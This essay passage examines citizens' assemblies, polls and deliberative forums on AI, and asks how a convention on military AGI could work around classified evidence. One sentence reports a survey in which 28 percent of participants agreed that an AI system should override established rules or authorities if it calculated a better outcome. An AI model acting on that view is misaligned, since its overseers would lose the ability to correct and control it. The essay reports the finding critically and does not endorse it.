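In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains that participants used Polis, an online tool on which people propose statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything outside the scope, which left 275 statements. They then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions.

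Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, which protected the smaller group from being outvoted. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One with unanimous support in the first group but 50 percent in the other would score only 0.5.

About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public constitution performed about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

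The public can evidently write usable rules for a chatbot. But the participants did not discuss the rules with one another, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a trial without the filter produced poor data. A national convention that did the same could not claim to mirror the population. Finally, the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, whereas a convention on military AI would mostly have to discuss such conflicts.

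In the same year, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for consulting the public. The programme was a competition to find methods, so it has no single result to compare with Meta's.

### Assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

No national or global citizens' assembly on AGI appears to have met yet. The recent deliberations on AI have been smaller, and have dealt with more immediate subjects:

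| Place and date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people over four days | AI and society |
| United States, October 2025 | 202 people, plus 52 from Colorado | A Colorado law on automated decisions |
| United States and India, November 2025 | 503 people | AI agents |
| Snohomish County, Washington, spring 2026 | 29 people over three weekends | The county's own use of AI |
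| North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, April to June 2026 | 78 people over eight days | AI in public services |

The Swiss assembly agreed on 20 proposals. A survey before the assembly found that 57 percent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and 10 percent trusted technology companies, according to EPFL. This is a good reason to let universities rather than AI companies choose the experts for a convention.

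The German and American local assemblies show how much time people will give. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the work in Snohomish County took around 40 hours. In North Rhine-Westphalia, organisers invited 5,000 people and 376 applied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. They then balanced the 78 members by age, sex, origin, education and size of community.

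Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the October 2025 deliberation had control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. Rose notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law under discussion. The subject of a convention on AGI could be replaced in the same way, so the convention's questions should not depend on the details of one bill or one model.

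The forum on AI agents came closest to the subject of military control. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk work but wary of letting them handle complex medical or financial tasks. People became more open to risky uses if the user had to give final approval. Many governments take the same position on weapons, though officers under attack have far less time to decide than people using an agent to shop.

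Participants in one private exercise did discuss AGI directly. In late 2025 Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, held five weekly conversations for paying members. Fifteen people registered and eight took part in the final session, which Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) transcribes. The organisers did not choose participants by lot, so the group's opinions are not evidence of what the public thinks. But even without a secret briefing, its members soon found the main difficulty with a treaty. One asked who would regulate Chinese companies and pointed out that nuclear weapons programmes are easier to detect than AI. Another suggested using AI to raise the alarm and having people check.

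The transcript also shows why a convention needs a neutral chair. The moderator declared a consensus that AI posed a serious threat, although two participants had just said that the danger was not inherent in its design. A formal vote would have recorded this disagreement.

### What polls on superintelligence leave out

Polls suggest that Americans are wary of superintelligence. In an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Other pollsters have found similar worries. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an April 2025 survey by political scientists in which 56 percent worried that AI would threaten humanity's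 future. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, including concern about its military use.

The wording of a poll question can make such concern look firmer than it is. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63 percent of adults agreed that AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question included weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, and was only about whether such uses "could" happen. A respondent could agree and still support large military purchases of AI.

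Many people have not settled on an opinion, a deeper problem that a better-designed poll would not solve. Members of Meta's control groups, for example, heard no new arguments from the organisers, yet many changed their answers enough to swap places with someone else. The overall percentage can still be stable because these changes largely cancel out. A poll therefore measures the public's first reaction quite accurately, but it does not show which people would keep their opinion after learning about the possible drawbacks of a ban or what a rival might do.

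Some pollsters try to fill this gap by explaining the subject first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told American respondents about AI's benefits and the concerns about it in its questionnaire. Such a survey is much cheaper than an assembly, and a government could use it to check whether a convention's conclusions would persuade people who had read a summary of the same evidence. But respondents cannot ask an expert a question or hear how a stranger would answer it.

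### France: how many of the 149?

Members can deliberate well and still achieve little. President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019 to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. He promised that, "without filter", he would put its proposals to parliament or a referendum or enact them directly as regulations. In June 2020 its 150 members presented 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways.

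Counts of how many proposals became law differ. The climate bill of 2021 drew on about 46 of them. Ministers claimed about 100, including budgets, decrees and measures they had adopted only in part. The environmental news site Reporterre counted proposals that the government had taken up unchanged, and in spring 2021 put them at about one in ten.

All three counts can be right. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. A minister could count that proposal as adopted and a campaigner as abandoned. When the convention's members met again in early 2021 to rate the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

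Macron had also promised a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution. It never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

The convention changed French law, probably more than most advisory bodies manage in a year. But Macron made a promise so broad that almost any result would break it, and nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as keeping it. A government convening an assembly on military AI should make a narrower, clearer promise. It could let the members decide, a year later, whether ministers had adopted, weakened or rejected each proposal.

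### Ireland: from assembly to referendum

Irish governments have had a clearer way to finish the process, because the constitution can change only by referendum. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair discussed same-sex marriage in 2013, and 79 percent of its members supported it. In the 2015 referendum, 62 percent of voters approved it. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair then considered abortion. In 2017, 64 percent of its members favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy, and the next year 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

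These results partly answer Cristina Lafont's worry that members of an assembly stop resembling the public once they have heard the evidence. The assembly's vote on abortion was very close to the public's. The convention and voters also took the same side on marriage, though the convention's majority was much larger.

The assemblies' record since then is weaker. In March 2024 Irish voters rejected an amendment on family by 68 percent and one on care by 74 percent, after an assembly on gender equality had recommended changes in both areas. The government's wording on care was weaker than the assembly wanted, so it is hard to tell whether voters were rejecting the assembly's idea or the government's version. Ministers have also put only a small share of the assemblies' recommendations to a vote.

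Few questions about military AI would need a constitutional amendment, even in Ireland, so a government would have to choose to hold a referendum. A treaty with technical annexes would also be difficult to put into one sentence on a ballot paper. A referendum on a single principle, such as never letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon, would be much more practical.

Ireland may try a citizens' assembly on AI first. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a parliamentary committee included one among its 85 recommendations. In Britain, University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that 99 officials, academics and others at an Edinburgh event called for a permanent assembly on AI. Neither government appears to have agreed to hold one.

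Permanent bodies may be harder to ignore. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Paris Citizens' Assembly produces more durable policies because its members draft measures with city legislators. International bodies have a harder task. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe had four panels of 200 citizens chosen by lot, 700,000 participants at events and 5 million visitors to its website, according to Fortune (2023). Some of its proposals would require new treaties, which every member state would have to approve and which governments have not begun to negotiate.

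### Whether companies act on what they hear

Companies could adopt a recommendation quickly, but they have made few commitments to do so. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. OpenAI did survey about 1,000 people in 2025 on how its models should behave, and said it had changed some of its rules as a result. Anthropic published a new constitution for its models in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and some outside experts, without the public consultation used in the 2023 experiment.

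Meta has continued to hold forums, including one in October 2024 with about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta then promised to publish more about how it uses the results, and Stanford arranged calls to tell earlier participants what had happened, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. These reforms are sensible, but they also suggest that, after three forums, outsiders had little idea what difference the first two had made.

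Organisers' own claims of influence tend to be vague. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that the British and American AI safety institutes, among others, used the project's worldwide surveys to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas", but it does not name a decision that the surveys changed. It also reports that 28 percent of participants agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, a finding that deserves more attention from anyone planning a military convention.

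Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that responses from over 100,000 people fed into the Bletchley summit and contributed to its declaration. The article cites no source next to the figure, and the British government does not seem to have published a consultation of that size. Without better evidence, advocates should not use the claim as a precedent. It is easier to confirm that Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow events around the summit and make recommendations.

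### Why Ireland's security forum was not an assembly

Rose would let the public set values and priorities, and have experts manage matters "beyond public view", such as national security. This division of labour is reasonable for most AI policy, but it could exclude citizens from the whole subject of military AGI.

In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had revived debate about Ireland's military neutrality, Micheál Martin, then prime minister, raised the idea of a citizens' assembly on the subject. He instead held a Consultative Forum on International Security Policy in June 2023, when he was foreign and defence minister. The forum, chaired by the political scientist Louise Richardson, consisted of public panels with invited speakers over four days in Cork, Galway and Dublin. Anyone could watch online or apply to attend, and more than 800 people and organisations sent in submissions,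 which were also open to all.

Martin said the country needed a broader, better-informed debate, and that the forum was not about a simple choice for or against neutrality. Opposition politicians and peace groups suspected him of avoiding an assembly because its members might have reached a conclusion he did not want. They also complained that too many speakers favoured closer military cooperation. President Michael D. Higgins, whose office normally keeps out of such disputes, criticised the prominence of military figures.

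Richardson's report that October found no popular mandate for abandoning neutrality. It also found that most of the experts wanted to reconsider the "triple lock", which requires approval from the UN, the government and parliament before Ireland can send more than 12 soldiers abroad. The government soon announced plans to remove the UN condition. The government could cite the forum in support, but no representative group of citizens had heard both sides and voted on that question.

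The forum met in public and discussed alliances, peacekeeping and cyberattacks without classified briefings, so secrecy does not explain why it was chosen over a citizens' assembly. An assembly could have heard the same speakers, along with some whom the critics preferred. The dispute was about who would choose the speakers and who would judge what had been learned, and organisers of a forum on AGI will face it too.

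Other countries have let citizens discuss security. In early 2021, about 150 Germans chosen by lot met online to discuss their country's role in the world, with peace and security as one of five subjects. Canada used Stanford's platform for a deliberation on foreign policy, which Barry and colleagues list among exercises that shifted opinions and increased trust in democratic processes. The two groups didn't need secret documents, but they also didn't have to judge a particular weapon or an enemy's plans.

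### How others handle secret evidence

Ordinary people sometimes hear state secrets as jurors. A 1980 American law lets judges in criminal trials replace classified documents with unclassified summaries or agreed statements of fact, provided the defendant still gets a fair trial. The rules do not require security clearances for jurors who need to see secret material. In a 2014 British terrorism trial, jurors heard much of the evidence in private and could not reveal it afterwards. British prosecutors can ask for extra background checks on jurors in such cases.

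A jury decides one case, usually about past events, with a judge and opposing lawyers to test the evidence. Members of an assembly would advise on policy, and their influence would depend on explaining their reasons to the public. If they could not describe the evidence that convinced them, they would be asking for the blind deference that Lafont objects to. Vetting would also make the assembly less representative, because officials might exclude people with foreign relatives, old convictions or radical politics. Even if every member passed, secrets shared with 150 people would soon leak.

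Parliamentary committees are smaller and more used to confidentiality. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of parliament. It sees classified material and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed, but it depends on the government for access. In 2018 the committee reported that British agencies had been more involved in the mistreatment of detainees than earlier inquiries had found. It ended its investigation early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

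Another model is to have scientists with security clearances review the secret evidence. In 1995 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, studied whether American nuclear weapons would remain reliable without test explosions. Its members saw the classified data and published a short unclassified summary, which concluded that the weapons would remain reliable. Within days, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a complete test ban. Outsiders could not check the calculations, but they knew who had done them and could use the conclusion in a public debate.

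A convention on military AGI could combine these arrangements. Its members would work in public, and a small panel of experts with security clearance would answer their factual questions as fully as secrecy allowed. Members should help choose the panel, and experts should be free to say when they disagree with the majority. Otherwise the defence ministry could influence what the citizens believed by choosing who briefed them.

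### What citizens could decide without the secrets

Much of what matters about military AGI is not classified, because it depends on values or on facts that governments already discuss openly:

| Question | Could citizens answer it from public evidence? |
|---|---|
| May a machine ever decide to kill without a person's approval? | Yes |
| How much extra risk of losing control would a military lead be worth? | Yes, given a published range of risk estimates |
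| Should foreign inspectors be allowed into the country's datacentres? | Mostly, though experts might have to judge what inspectors could learn |
| Is a rival close to building AGI? | Only roughly |
| Would the nuclear deterrent survive an attack that used AI? | No |

For the questions in between, organisers could check whether knowing a secret would change members' recommendations. For example, published estimates of a rival's chance of building AGI within a year might run from 5 to 60 percent. Members could say what their government should do at different points in that range. If they would accept a verified slowdown at both 5 and 60 percent, they do not need to know the classified estimate. If they would accept it only below 30 percent, they could publish that condition, and the cleared panel could report whether the classified estimate is below 30 percent.

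If citizens set a condition for a decision and a panel with access to the intelligence judged whether it was met, citizens would have influence without seeing the intelligence themselves, but they would not be protected from bad intelligence. In 2002 and 2003, American and British agencies wrongly told their governments that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A panel that saw only the agencies' conclusions would probably have repeated the mistake, so it would need the underlying evidence and enough time to question the analysts. The government should also promise to publish the intelligence estimate after a fixed period, so that the citizens could check whether the panel had applied their condition honestly.
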